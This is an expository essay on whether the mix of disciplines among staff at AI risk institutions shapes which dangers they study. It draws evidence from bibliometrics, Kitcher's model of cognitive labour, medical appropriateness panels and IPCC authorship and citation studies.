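# How the Disciplines of the People in AI Risk Institutions Affect Which Dangers They Study

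## The question and what would count as evidence

Institutions that study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) include university centres, non-profit research groups, teams inside AI companies and government institutes. Many of them recruit from a few fields, above all machine learning, the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data. Critics say that this narrow recruitment determines which dangers the institutions study and which they miss. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar criticism of research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss. Others make it about the split between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. AI safety centres on misbehaving or uncontrollable systems and on catastrophe, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to philosophers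 such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. AI ethics centres on bias, injustice and harms from systems already in use.

The weak form of the claim is that an institution's mix of disciplines influences what it studies, so replacing some of its staff with people trained in other fields, and changing nothing else, would shift the topics somewhat. The strong form is that the mix determines the topics. Someone who knew only the staff's disciplines could then predict the research agenda, and learning about the institution's funding or official task would hardly improve the prediction. The weak form is easy to believe but not very informative without an estimate of the effect's size. The strong form is much easier to disprove, since a single institution that changed its agenda while keeping its staff would count heavily against it.

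### Terms and measures

A *threat model* describes how a harm would come about, including its source, the steps that lead to it, and who or what suffers. A *failure mode* is one particular way in which a system, or the institutions around it, can go wrong. For example, one threat model is that a chatbot helps an amateur grow a dangerous virus, which then escapes. A failure mode within it is that the chatbot's filter misses the request. An institution's *disciplinary makeup* is the mix of fields in which the people who do or direct its work trained. It includes directors because one physicist in charge may matter more than ten on the staff. An institution's *mandate* is the task and the limits that its founders or funders set for it.

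*Attention* is the measurable share of papers, pages, staff or money that goes to a threat model. Researchers often measure it with bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and their authors, topics and references. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, sorted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic. Interpretability, which examines what happens inside a model, made up 34.9% of them. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, made up 19.3%, and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its makers intend, made up 18.2%. Almost none of the papers were about the catastrophes that people in the field warn the public about. These counts can understate concern about catastrophe, because the three large categories are all techniques. A researcher who fears a deceptive AI system may spend years on interpretability without publishing a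 paper that would be classified under catastrophe.

### When neglect is a blind spot

A *disciplinary blind spot* is a credible threat model that gets less attention than it merits because people with the relevant training are absent or unheard. To show that one exists, a critic needs more than a count of papers. The critic needs evidence that the absence or exclusion of these people caused the neglect, and a standard for how much attention the threat merits that is independent of the critic's own sense of what matters. Without such a standard, the critic is only restating a disagreement about priorities.

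Medicine has something like such a standard in the burden of disease, which researchers count in deaths or in years of healthy life lost. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, compared US National Institutes of Health spending on 27 diseases with five measures of their burden, and found that burden accounted for less than 3% of the variation in spending. A mismatch does not always mean that a disease is neglected, because other funders may cover it. One British funding programme spent proportionally less on cancer, heart disease and musculoskeletal disease than their burden would suggest, but *National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme research funding and UK burden of disease* notes that three large charities already pay for research on those diseases. A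 closer match can also mislead. *Global distribution of research efforts*, which linked 8.6 million publications to two decades of burden data, found that research and disease had become much better aligned since 1999, mainly because infectious disease had declined in some regions and not because research had shifted to follow the burden.

Nobody can measure the burden of harms that have not happened yet, so for AI the nearest substitute is expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a series of anonymous rounds in which participants see one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. Even assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic precautions, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and only five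 of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. These ratings have defects as a standard, several of which Saeri and colleagues list. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is a low threshold for a harm that spreads across a whole economy. The experts did not rate how tractable each risk is. A panel of experts also has its own disciplinary makeup, so a standard based on its answers may share the bias it is meant to detect.

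*AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes closer to what "merits" should mean, but it covers only security and uses a panel of just over 20 experts. Its cost-effectiveness score weighs each area's importance against the effort it would take and how much others already address it.

### Undone science and the division of cognitive labour

One older idea behind the debate is what sociologists of science call "undone science". *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines it as research that social movements or civil society groups think worthwhile but that others have "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored". One of its cases is the dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. Regulators and industry tested substances one at a time for proof of harm. Environmental groups wanted to presume the whole class dangerous and develop alternatives, and they argued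 that testing many thousands of compounds and by-products individually was impossible. The two sides therefore disagreed about which research was missing. In British breast cancer charities, the disagreement was within a single movement. A marginal group wanted research on environmental causes, while most advocates backed the genetic research that scientists already favoured.

Frickel and colleagues attribute undone science mainly to power: elites set funding agendas, and the research that results tends to reflect their assumptions and interests. The concept therefore gives only limited support to the claim about disciplines, because an institution could hire from ten new fields and still leave the same work undone if the same people controlled the funding.

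The other idea comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagines a community of chemists who want the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography seems more likely to work than building models by guesswork, so every chemist reasonably picks it. The community fails because only the models would have worked. Kitcher gives a method used by *n* people a chance of success of *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If at most one of the methods can work, the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. Calling the better method 1 and the other 2, the best number of chemists to put on method 1, out of *N*, is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*).

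Suppose 20 chemists are choosing between two methods, with ceilings of 60% for crystallography and 30% for the other, and *k* = 0.2 (figures chosen for illustration). If they all work on crystallography, the chance of success is 59%. The best split, 12 and 8, raises it to 79%. Kitcher's surprising result is that vanity can produce much of this gain, because a scientist who wants the prize has fewer rivals on the unfashionable method. With these figures, prize-seekers settle at 15 and 5, which gives a 76% chance. But this assumes that people can switch methods. If 18 of the 20 know only crystallography, they can't switch even if they want the prize, and the chance is at most 68%.

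Kitcher mentions the difficulty of retraining only in passing, at the end, but it seems to be serious. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers and inventors moved from their earlier work across millions of papers and patents, and found that the further they moved, the less impact their new work had (a "pivot penalty"). *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and its successors, traces many of the benefits of dividing labour to differences among the researchers.

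### Four routes from makeup to attention

Recruitment is the most direct way that disciplines affect which dangers an institution studies. People arrive with questions they already find interesting, so an institution that hires labour economists will get questions about wages.

Training also gives researchers their methods, and they tend to study what those methods can reach. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and asked them to rate four risk scenarios, including human extinction. The disciplines agreed closely on how severe the risks were but differed over how to study them. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and organisations around it, rated methods that involve human participants 0.74 points more useful than other methods. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical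 researchers. Two groups can therefore be equally worried about a danger and still produce quite different evidence about it. If a danger shows up only in studies of people, a group that seldom runs such studies may produce little evidence of it.

Researchers also pick up topics from the people they talk to and write with, and most networks show homophily, a surplus of links between members of the same group. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration across disciplines than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. Adding a sociologist to a group of engineers may therefore not change what the engineers study if none of them write papers with the sociologist.

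Directors, grant-makers and doctoral supervisors set the agenda, so their training may count for more than anyone else's, even if they forbid nothing. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield and outsiders published markedly more, drawing on a different literature. Outsiders had been reluctant to challenge these scientists, who had mostly not used money or journals to keep them away.

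### Rival explanations

Any of these routes could produce a lopsided agenda, but so could several things that have little to do with researchers' training, most obviously a team's mandate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that AI companies typically monitor two to four kinds of risk, drawn from cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company team assigned only those risks would neglect unemployment whatever its members' disciplines. But the mandate itself may reflect the backgrounds of the people who wrote it. That is hard to rule out, because only three of the companies scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded other risks.

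Funding has a similar effect. One interviewee told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper cost under $1,000; another had lost the grant for a study of human participants that would have cost about $300,000. Researchers of all disciplines reported these pressures about equally, which suggests that cost would favour computational research even in an institution with a good mix of disciplines.

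The influence of shared values is harder to separate from that of training, because people with the same training often have similar values. A machine learning researcher may have joined an institute out of fear of human extinction, and an economist with the same fear might choose the same projects. Researchers can also reasonably neglect a danger they consider grave if they see nothing useful they could do about it. The available evidence affects their choices too, since a harm with court records and employment statistics is easier to study than one that has never occurred.

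Staff lists alone cannot rule out reverse causation, because an institution may choose a danger first and then hire people to study it. For example, a centre founded to study engineered pandemics will employ biologists, so its staff will match its agenda without having caused it.

### A ladder of evidence

The weakest evidence is a correlation, where institutions or literatures with different people study different things. For example, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that the effects of AI on working conditions feature much more in AI ethics writing than in AI safety writing. A correlation must first be stronger than the one in a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows what chance alone would produce. Even then, it is consistent with nearly every rival explanation listed above.

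Better evidence comes from asking different groups to judge the same material. If their verdicts differ, the evidence and the task can't be the reason. The scenario ratings that Bo and colleagues collected are a small example. Self-selection could still explain a difference, since people choose their fields and may have held their views before they started. Survey answers also can't establish what an institution will go on to fund.

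The strongest evidence would come from a change of people while the mandate stays fixed, ideally for reasons unrelated to the research. Such cases are rare, and the best one concerns gender. Truffa and Wong (2025), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, studied 76 all-male US universities that began to admit women between 1960 and 1990. They compared the change in each university's output after the switch with the change over the same years at universities that had not yet switched. Research on gender rose by 44%. A causal reading is possible because the universities switched largely in response to falling applications and student quality, not because their faculty had taken up new topics. An earlier version of the paper, Truffa and Wong (2022), also separates the effect of recruitment from that of exposure to new colleagues and students. The universities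 did hire more people with an interest in gender, but researchers already there before the switch raised their own output on the subject by 54%, and this change of interest accounts for at least half of the total effect.

This strongly supports the weak claim as a general mechanism, but it is not direct evidence about disciplines, and the newcomers were mostly undergraduates. The evidence from the deaths that Azoulay and colleagues studied is more direct in one respect, because the entrants came from other fields.

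### A hypothetical institute

Suppose an AI safety institute has 20 researchers: 18 from machine learning, one economist and one lawyer. Each writes five papers over two years. Five of the 100 papers are about labour-market harm, such as mass unemployment or falling wages.

The institute's 5% for inequality and unemployment is reasonable if attention should be proportional to each risk's chance of catastrophe, as estimated by Saeri and colleagues under pragmatic precautions. Inequality and unemployment scores 11 points. The five highest risks add up to 58 points and the other 19 score between 5 and 10 points each, so the total for all 24 is between 153 and 248. The proportionate share is therefore between 4% and 7%. If economics departments elsewhere already cover the subject, the institute might reasonably do less. Someone who weighs harms differently will get another figure, and will have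 to defend the weights.

The cause is equally uncertain. The fact that one economist wrote five papers fits the recruitment explanation exactly, but it also fits all the rival explanations. The institute's records could narrow down the possibilities.

| What the records show | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The economist wrote all five papers and nobody else proposed one | Recruitment, or the methods people know |
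| Several staff proposed labour studies and the director refused them | Who sets the agenda |
| The director approved the studies and the funder refused them | Funding |
| The charter named uncontrollable AI systems before the first hire | Mandate, with reverse causation behind the staff list |
| The economist, too, ranks labour harm below extinction | Shared values |
| Staff think the harm grave but see no useful study they could do | Tractability or lack of evidence |

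A change of staff would be stronger evidence. Suppose five of the machine learning researchers leave for company salaries, and the director, unable to match the pay, replaces them with five economists, who join the one already there. The charter and grant stay the same. The comparison would be worthless if the director had hired the economists to study wages. If the share of the institute's papers that are about labour rises from 5% to 30%, the six economists are writing their usual five papers each, and recruitment explains the whole rise. If it rises to 36%, their colleagues have started to write about labour too. If it stays near 5%, the new economists have taken up the institute's existing topics, and its mandate, money or the director's preferences look like a better explanation of what it studies.

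Testing the strong claim, that an institute's mix of disciplines determines what it studies, requires the opposite experiment, which keeps the same 20 people and gives them a new charter about work and wages. If the share of their work on labour then jumps to 40%, the mix of disciplines did not determine what this institute studied, although it may still have influenced it.

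## Medical panels: the same evidence judged by different specialists

Medical researchers have come close to testing the staff change imagined for the hypothetical institute. Since the 1980s they have given panels of doctors the same questions, often with the same summary of the evidence, and in a few studies they varied the members' specialties.

### How an appropriateness panel works

Most of these studies use the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method. RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the mid-1980s to measure how often doctors overuse or underuse a procedure. Randomised trials seldom cover all the kinds of patients doctors treat, so the method adds expert judgement to the trial results. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps.

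A research team first summarises the literature on the procedure. With clinicians who know the procedure well, the team also writes a list of scenarios describing imaginary patients with different symptoms, histories and test results. These lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery. One scenario for heart operations describes a patient at low to moderate surgical risk who has disease in two coronary arteries, a weakened heart, a very abnormal stress test, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment.

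The panel often has nine members. Each reads the summary and, alone at home, rates every scenario from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), ignoring cost. A 5 can mean that the two are about equal or that the member can't tell. The members then meet for a day or two. Each receives a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of everyone's. They discuss the scenarios they disagreed on and rate the whole list again, without pressure to agree. A scenario counts as appropriate if the median of the second ratings is 7 or more, inappropriate if it is 3 or less, and uncertain if it is in between. If the members disagree widely, the scenario counts as uncertain whatever the median.

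In a panel of nine, the median is the fifth-highest rating, so it takes five members who favour a procedure to get a scenario classified as appropriate. When members' opinions differ by profession, replacing one or two members can change the classification of many scenarios.

### Panels with different members

*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two nine-member RAND panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain in 1990 and 1991. One consisted entirely of chiropractors, who practise manipulation for a living, and the other mixed chiropractors with medical doctors. *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992) gives the all-chiropractor panel's ratings of 1,570 scenarios. Of the scenarios on which each panel's members agreed, the all-chiropractor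 panel rated 33% appropriate and 45% inappropriate, while the mixed panel rated 9% appropriate and 54% inappropriate.

The mixed panel was hardly hostile to manipulation. Keating (1993), in *Perspectives on the RAND Report*, quotes a critic of chiropractic, William Jarvis, who complained that four of its nine members were chiropractors and that the profession had paid for the study. If anything, those four seats make the comparison more striking, because a difference in the other five went with a more than threefold difference in the share rated appropriate. The payment can't easily account for the gap, since both panels belonged to the same project. A later RAND study of manipulation for chronic back pain, *Determining the Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation and Mobilization* (Coulter, Whitley and colleagues, 2018), used a multidisciplinary panel, so its ratings can't show whether the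 gap persists.

Scott and Black (1991) found a similar difference over gallbladder removal. A panel of surgeons rated 29% of scenarios appropriate and 27% inappropriate, while a panel from several specialties rated 13% appropriate and 50% inappropriate.

Any two panels will differ somewhat, even if their members have the same training. In Chassin (1989), two similar panels, four years apart, rated 96 scenarios for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They put 82 of the scenarios (85%) in the same category, and the number rated appropriate fell only from 65 to 61. This difference is far smaller than the gap between the chiropractors and the mixed panel. But similar panels may disagree more when the research is weaker. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study in which three randomly selected panels agreed less about hysterectomy than three others did about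 heart operations, where the evidence was much stronger. The trials had left the value of manipulation unsettled, and there was only one panel of each kind, so chance could account for part of the gap between the chiropractors and the mixed panel.

These percentages are also of scenarios, not patients. Park and colleagues (1989) found that 2.7% of 300 angiography scenarios covered more than half of the real cases. A panel could therefore change its mind about dozens of scenarios and affect hardly any patients.

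Researchers can avoid differences between meetings by comparing specialists on the same panel. Kahan and colleagues (1996) did this for six procedures, dividing panel members into doctors who performed the procedure, doctors who treated related diseases, and primary care doctors. The table gives the share of scenarios that each group rated appropriate.

| Procedure | Doctors who perform it | Doctors in related fields | Primary care doctors |
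|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiography | 58% | 45% | 23% |
| Carotid endarterectomy (clearing an artery in the neck) | 34% | 16% | 14% |
| Coronary bypass surgery | 47% | 39% | 31% |
| Repair of a swollen abdominal aorta | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| Cataract surgery | 53% | 54% | 40% |
| Coronary angioplasty (widening a narrowed artery) | 36% | 42% | 27% |

On average, doctors who performed a procedure rated it about one point higher than primary care doctors did. The primary care doctors also moved further towards the panel's median between the two rounds than anyone else. They may have learned from the specialists or deferred to them. If they deferred, adding a generalist to a panel changes its verdicts less than the generalist's first ratings would suggest.

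Hutchings and Raine (2006) found the same pattern in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, which covered 22 studies that compared individuals within groups and 30 that compared groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it more favourably than those who don't. Apart from specialty, the review found little general evidence about which characteristics of group members matter. Comparisons between countries showed no clear pattern, although some found large differences. In one by Brook and colleagues (1988), a British panel put 46% of heart scenarios in a lower category than an American panel did, and only 2% in a higher one.

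### How well a profession predicts a rating

Many of these studies treated every rating as independent, although one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. This makes differences look more certain than they are. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues allowed for this in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (2007), which analysed ratings by 346 English general practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals. They were in 20 groups, ten of which contained only GPs. Participants rated, again from 1 to 9, 64 statements that one of four treatments was a good option for a certain kind of patient with chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic back pain.

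For chronic fatigue syndrome, the GPs' first-round ratings were an estimated 1.2 points lower than the mental health professionals' for cognitive behavioural therapy and 0.6 points lower for behavioural therapy. The GPs' ratings were about 0.3 points higher for antidepressants and a brief form of psychodynamic therapy.

Even the largest of these gaps is small compared with the variation among individuals. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, single ratings by otherwise similar people of the same profession have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If a randomly chosen GP and a randomly chosen mental health professional both rate cognitive behavioural therapy, the mental health professional will give the higher rating about 68% of the time (treating the scale as continuous), compared with 50% if profession made no difference. This fits the weak claim about disciplines much better than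 the strong one.

The second round did not remove the gap. Participants moved about 0.3 points towards their group's median for every point that separated them from it, but the mental health professionals also shifted in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy by 0.12 points more than the GPs did. Together, these estimates imply that the gap shrank from 1.2 points to about 1.0. Fewer than one in ten invited clinicians took part, so the participants may have held stronger views than their colleagues.

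### Published guidelines

Published guidelines matter more to patients than ratings in an experiment, but researchers can't randomly assign who writes them. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris et al., 2012) examined 12 guidelines on screening mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk of breast cancer. The guidelines had 178 physician authors. Primary care physicians made up 38% of them where the guideline recommended routine screening and 90% where it did not. The recommendation was also related to how much the lead author had recently published on breast disease.

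Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors had about six times the odds of recommending routine screening. But there were so few guidelines that the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to infinity, which is compatible with no effect. Causation could also run the other way, because an organisation that already favoured screening could have chosen authors who agreed.

### Training, income and knowledge

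Surgeons may favour an operation because of their training, because they earn their living from operations, or because they know better than other doctors what the operation achieves. Most of the studies can't separate these explanations, since the same surgeons have the training, the income and the experience.

Ratings also differed within a single specialty. Among practising physicians who rated angiography after a heart attack, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures gave higher ratings than cardiologists who did not. In uncomplicated cases, doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery also gave higher ratings than doctors elsewhere. Doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, American insurers that provide care through their own network, gave lower ones. Some of the apparent effect of specialty may therefore come from doctors' daily work and their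 employers, although doctors who believe in a procedure may also be more likely to take it up. Hiring people from another discipline would do little about such an effect if they then did the same work for the same employer.

Income alone doesn't explain the results well either. On the panels Kahan and colleagues studied, the surgeons, who did not perform angioplasty, approved it in more scenarios than the cardiologists who did. In the English experiment, the mental health professionals were less keen than the GPs on brief psychodynamic therapy, even though it is a psychological treatment. Hutchings and Raine also found that people subject to performance criteria are more critical of them than other people are. Self-interest is a more natural explanation for this finding, but these people may also know best how the criteria would work in practice.

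Specialists' advice often departs from the research, which suggests that their ratings don't simply reflect better knowledge. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman, 2006) describes a comparison in which experts' published recommendations on heart attacks often conflicted with the pooled results of trials. In another study it cites, review authors with more expertise had stronger opinions beforehand, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, as it was then called, let such experts join its guideline groups' discussions but not vote.

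The ratings also contain value judgements, which better knowledge would not settle. Silverstein and Ballard (1998) asked a nine-member panel to rate the appropriateness of aortic repair and to estimate patients' chances of survival with and without it. By the panel's estimates, surgery improved five-year survival enough to count as appropriate in 49% of scenarios, but the panel directly rated it appropriate in only 36%.

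### Whether mixed groups judge better

Mixed panels reach different verdicts, but not necessarily better ones. Fretheim and colleagues make this point and add that the case for multidisciplinary panels rests largely on logic, such as the expectation that individual biases will balance out. Hutchings and Raine also prefer mixed panels, because they can consider a wider range of opinions. In a direct comparison, however, the English experiment found that groups made up only of GPs agreed with the research evidence more often than mixed groups did. The 16 groups that met in person agreed with it only 51% of the time. Giving a group the literature review improved agreement.

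The best-known general argument for mixed groups is a theorem from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". They imagine a problem with a finite number of possible solutions, each with a value, and one best solution. From any starting point, a problem solver either moves to a better solution or stays put. Group members take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck, until nobody can improve the result.

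The theorem assumes that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, that for every solution except the best, someone in the population can improve on it, that one type of solver has the highest average score, and that the pool of candidates is very large. Under these conditions, a sufficiently large group drawn at random does better than an equally large group of the individually best solvers in the pool.

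An invented example shows why. Four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and every starting point is equally likely. Type A can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but can't improve on 3. Type B can only get from 3 to 4. On their own, A averages 3.75 points and B 2.75. In a large pool with equal numbers of each, the three best individuals are all As. Together they still average 3.75, because they all get stuck if they start at 3. Three people drawn at random average 3.81, because three times out of four the group includes both types and always reaches 4. But a random pair averages only 3.63, less than a pair of As.

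The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". One of the main problems, as the example shows, is that the team of the "best" is one solver copied several times, so the theorem compares a varied group with a single individual. The theorem's assumptions also guarantee that a varied enough group never gets stuck. Thompson attributes the success of random groups in Hong and Page's computer simulations to the randomness itself. Defenders of the model reply that these groups succeed because their members differ. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the simulations. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that these models can't reliably show whether or when it does.

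Page argues more broadly in *Making the Difference* that different problem-solving tools can achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone, and this argument doesn't depend on copies of one solver. The example supports this, since one A and one B together always reach 4. But this is a reason to choose people whose skills complement each other, not to draw them at random, and whoever chooses them has to know which skills are missing.

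The model assumes that everyone agrees which of two options is better as soon as they see them. For medical panels, this is the most doubtful assumption, though both sides of the dispute mostly don't question it. Surgeons and primary care doctors disagree about this kind of ranking, and a panel has no list of correct answers to check.

### What is missing from the list

A panel can amend its list of scenarios at the meeting, but other people, including clinicians experienced in the procedure, write the initial list. They usually take the procedure as given and write scenarios for deciding which patients should have it. An institution that studies risks must first decide which dangers to consider at all.

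Omissions from a list are hard to notice. Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) gave car mechanics and novices a branching diagram of possible causes of a breakdown, with some branches missing. The diagram looked complete, and both groups failed to consider the missing causes. Naming a possibility also makes it seem more likely. Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) asked two groups of doctors about a patient with abdominal pain. The first group gave a 50% chance that the cause was neither gastroenteritis nor ectopic pregnancy. The second group saw a form that also named two other possible diagnoses, and its estimates for all causes except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy added up to 69%.

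Lomas and colleagues (1987) tested more directly whether a group's makeup affects what it lists, by having groups write their own lists. Two groups of stroke patients and one group of doctors, nurses and speech therapists each listed the situations in which a stroke patient most needs to be able to communicate. The two patient groups had 52% of their situations in common, while the clinicians' agreement with the patients was only 37%. Training may not be the only reason for this gap, because patients and clinicians differ in many other ways.

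## The IPCC: its authors' disciplines and the dangers its reports cover

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to tell governments what researchers know about climate change. People often compare the UN's panel on AI with it. IPCC authors join only once a report has an outline, much as doctors on an appropriateness panel rate scenarios that other people wrote. Within their chapters, however, they decide which research to rely on and whether the evidence about a danger is good enough to support a number. The IPCC has published six sets of reports so far, with enough references for researchers to measure which kinds of knowledge the reports include.

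### Three working groups

The IPCC divides its work among three working groups, each with its own subject and mix of disciplines. *Inside the IPCC*, by O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, describes these groups based on attending twelve meetings of lead authors and conducting more than 200 interviews. Working Group I consists mostly of physical scientists and covers the physical science of the climate. Working Group II mixes social and physical scientists and covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them. Working Group III consists mainly of engineers and quantitative social scientists and covers ways to limit warming (mitigation). Each group writes a long report with a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line.

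A question given to one IPCC working group may never reach the people in another who have studied it. Petersen (2022), in *Disciplines*, gives the example of the indices that compare the warming effects of different greenhouse gases. Researchers had already worked out ways to include the damage each gas causes and the cost of cutting its emissions. But it was harder for the IPCC to use that work because Working Group I, which had no social scientists, was responsible for the indices.

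Standring explains in *Participant Diversity* how the IPCC chooses its authors. Once a report has an outline, the secretariat asks governments and observer organisations for nominations. Experts send their CVs to an official contact, who may forward all of them or make a selection first. Standring told Tandon (2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*) that in some countries this selection is political and candidates have to be "friendly" to the government. The co-chairs of each working group then choose the chapter teams, looking first for people who know the chapter's subject, then for a balance of regions, of men and women, and of newcomers and veterans. They chose 831 of 3,598 nominees for the Fifth Assessment (2013–14) and 721 of 2,858 for the Sixth (2021–23), the latest complete one.

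This order builds in reverse causation, since a chapter on glaciers has glaciologists because its outline called for them.

The author teams have become much more varied by gender and region. By Tandon's count, the first report, in 1990, had roughly 100 authors, of whom 8 were women. More than a third of the sixth report's authors were women. The share of authors from the global south, broadly the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, rose from 11% to 38%. Tandon's data don't include disciplines. Standring argues that the IPCC finds it easier to count gender, country and experience than differences of viewpoint, and may therefore treat diversity as box-ticking. Standring cites Corbera and colleagues (2016), who studied the Fifth Assessment's mitigation report and found that many of its authors nominally from the global south belonged to academic networks based in the north.

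*Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) cites two studies, including Corbera and colleagues', for the finding that engineers and economists dominate Working Group III. So the best evidence about the authors' makeup covers only one of the three working groups. For the other two, researchers have mostly studied the literature that the reports cite.

### What the reports cite

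Bjurström and Polk (2011) examined the journals cited in the Third Assessment Report of 2001 and found that the natural sciences dominated, especially the earth sciences. Many critics took such findings as proof that the IPCC was biased towards natural science and, within the social sciences, towards economics, but they had no baseline for comparison. If most research on climate change is natural science, a fair summary of it will cite mostly natural science.

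In *A topography of climate change research*, Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020) supplied the missing baseline, each field's share of the literature on climate change. They collected more than 400,000 publications on the subject from the Web of Science, a database of academic literature, and matched them to the references in IPCC reports. They then divided each field's share of the IPCC's citations by its share of the collection. A field with 10% of the literature and 13.2% of the citations, for example, would score 1.32.

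The social sciences had been under-represented in the Third Assessment, as the critics said, but by the Fifth they were the most over-represented of the six broad fields in the study. Political science was better represented than economics. The under-represented fields were agricultural science and engineering.

Callaghan and colleagues also used software to sort the publications into 140 topics by which words tend to occur together. The topic of adaptation was 2.2 times as common in the IPCC's citations as in the literature. Buildings were 3.3 times as common in the literature as in the citations, and biochar, a charcoal that can store carbon in soil, was 3.6 times as common. Waste and cement were also more than three times as common there.

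These results fit poorly with a simple theory that authors favour their own disciplines. Engineers and economists are said to dominate the mitigation group, yet its reports cite less than a proportional share of the technical literature on buildings and cement, and close to a proportional share on topics such as policy and prices. The label "engineer" may be too broad, since someone who models whole energy systems need not know much about cement. Some topics may also be under-represented because they are new, as most of the under-represented mitigation topics are. Almost nobody had published on biochar, for example, before the period covered by the Fifth Assessment.

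Callaghan and colleagues stress that proportional citation is not an ideal, because some research is more useful to governments than other research. Their collection also leaves out some books and most reports published outside journals. If these contain a lot of social science that the IPCC ignores, the score of 1.32 is too high. Still, social science made up only about 10% of the literature they collected, so they attribute the perceived lack of it in IPCC reports to a shortage of research or funding, not to bias in the IPCC.

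*The (marginal) role of social science* (Sovacool, 2020) describes a study of 4.3 million awards from 332 donors, worth $1.3 trillion, and reports that the social sciences receive the least funding for research on climate change. If so, appointing more sociologists as IPCC authors would not give them much more sociology to cite.

However, the IPCC influences what researchers study, so the literature is not a wholly independent baseline. Petersen describes several ways this happens. IPCC authors point out gaps in the research and then fill them. Being a lead author helps people publish, which gives them more influence in the next report. In the 1990s, funders influenced by the IPCC paid for work on uncertainties in physical science but much less for work on the human side of climate change. An early imbalance among the authors could therefore have produced an imbalance in the literature, which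 would later make the IPCC's citations look proportionate.

### Integrated assessment models

Working Group III's use of integrated assessment models is the clearest example of a single approach with unusual influence. These computer models combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system and the climate. Researchers use them to work out, for instance, how the world could keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost.

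To measure this influence, Gusheva and colleagues analysed all 33,585 references in the mitigation reports of the six assessments. They compiled a list of 185 modellers from the most cited names in each report and the staff of 20 leading models. On average, these modellers had written or co-written 10.2% of the references. In a keyword search, integrated assessment made up only 1% to 5% of the literature on mitigation, so it appeared to be three to eight times as prominent in the reports as in the literature.

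That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 10.2% includes any paper by one of the 185 modellers, even if it uses no integrated assessment model, while the keyword search finds only papers that mention such models in the title, abstract or keywords. The evidence that influence is concentrated among modellers is stronger. In every report since the Third Assessment, they made up at least 45% of the 30 most cited researchers, and in the Fifth they made up 70%.

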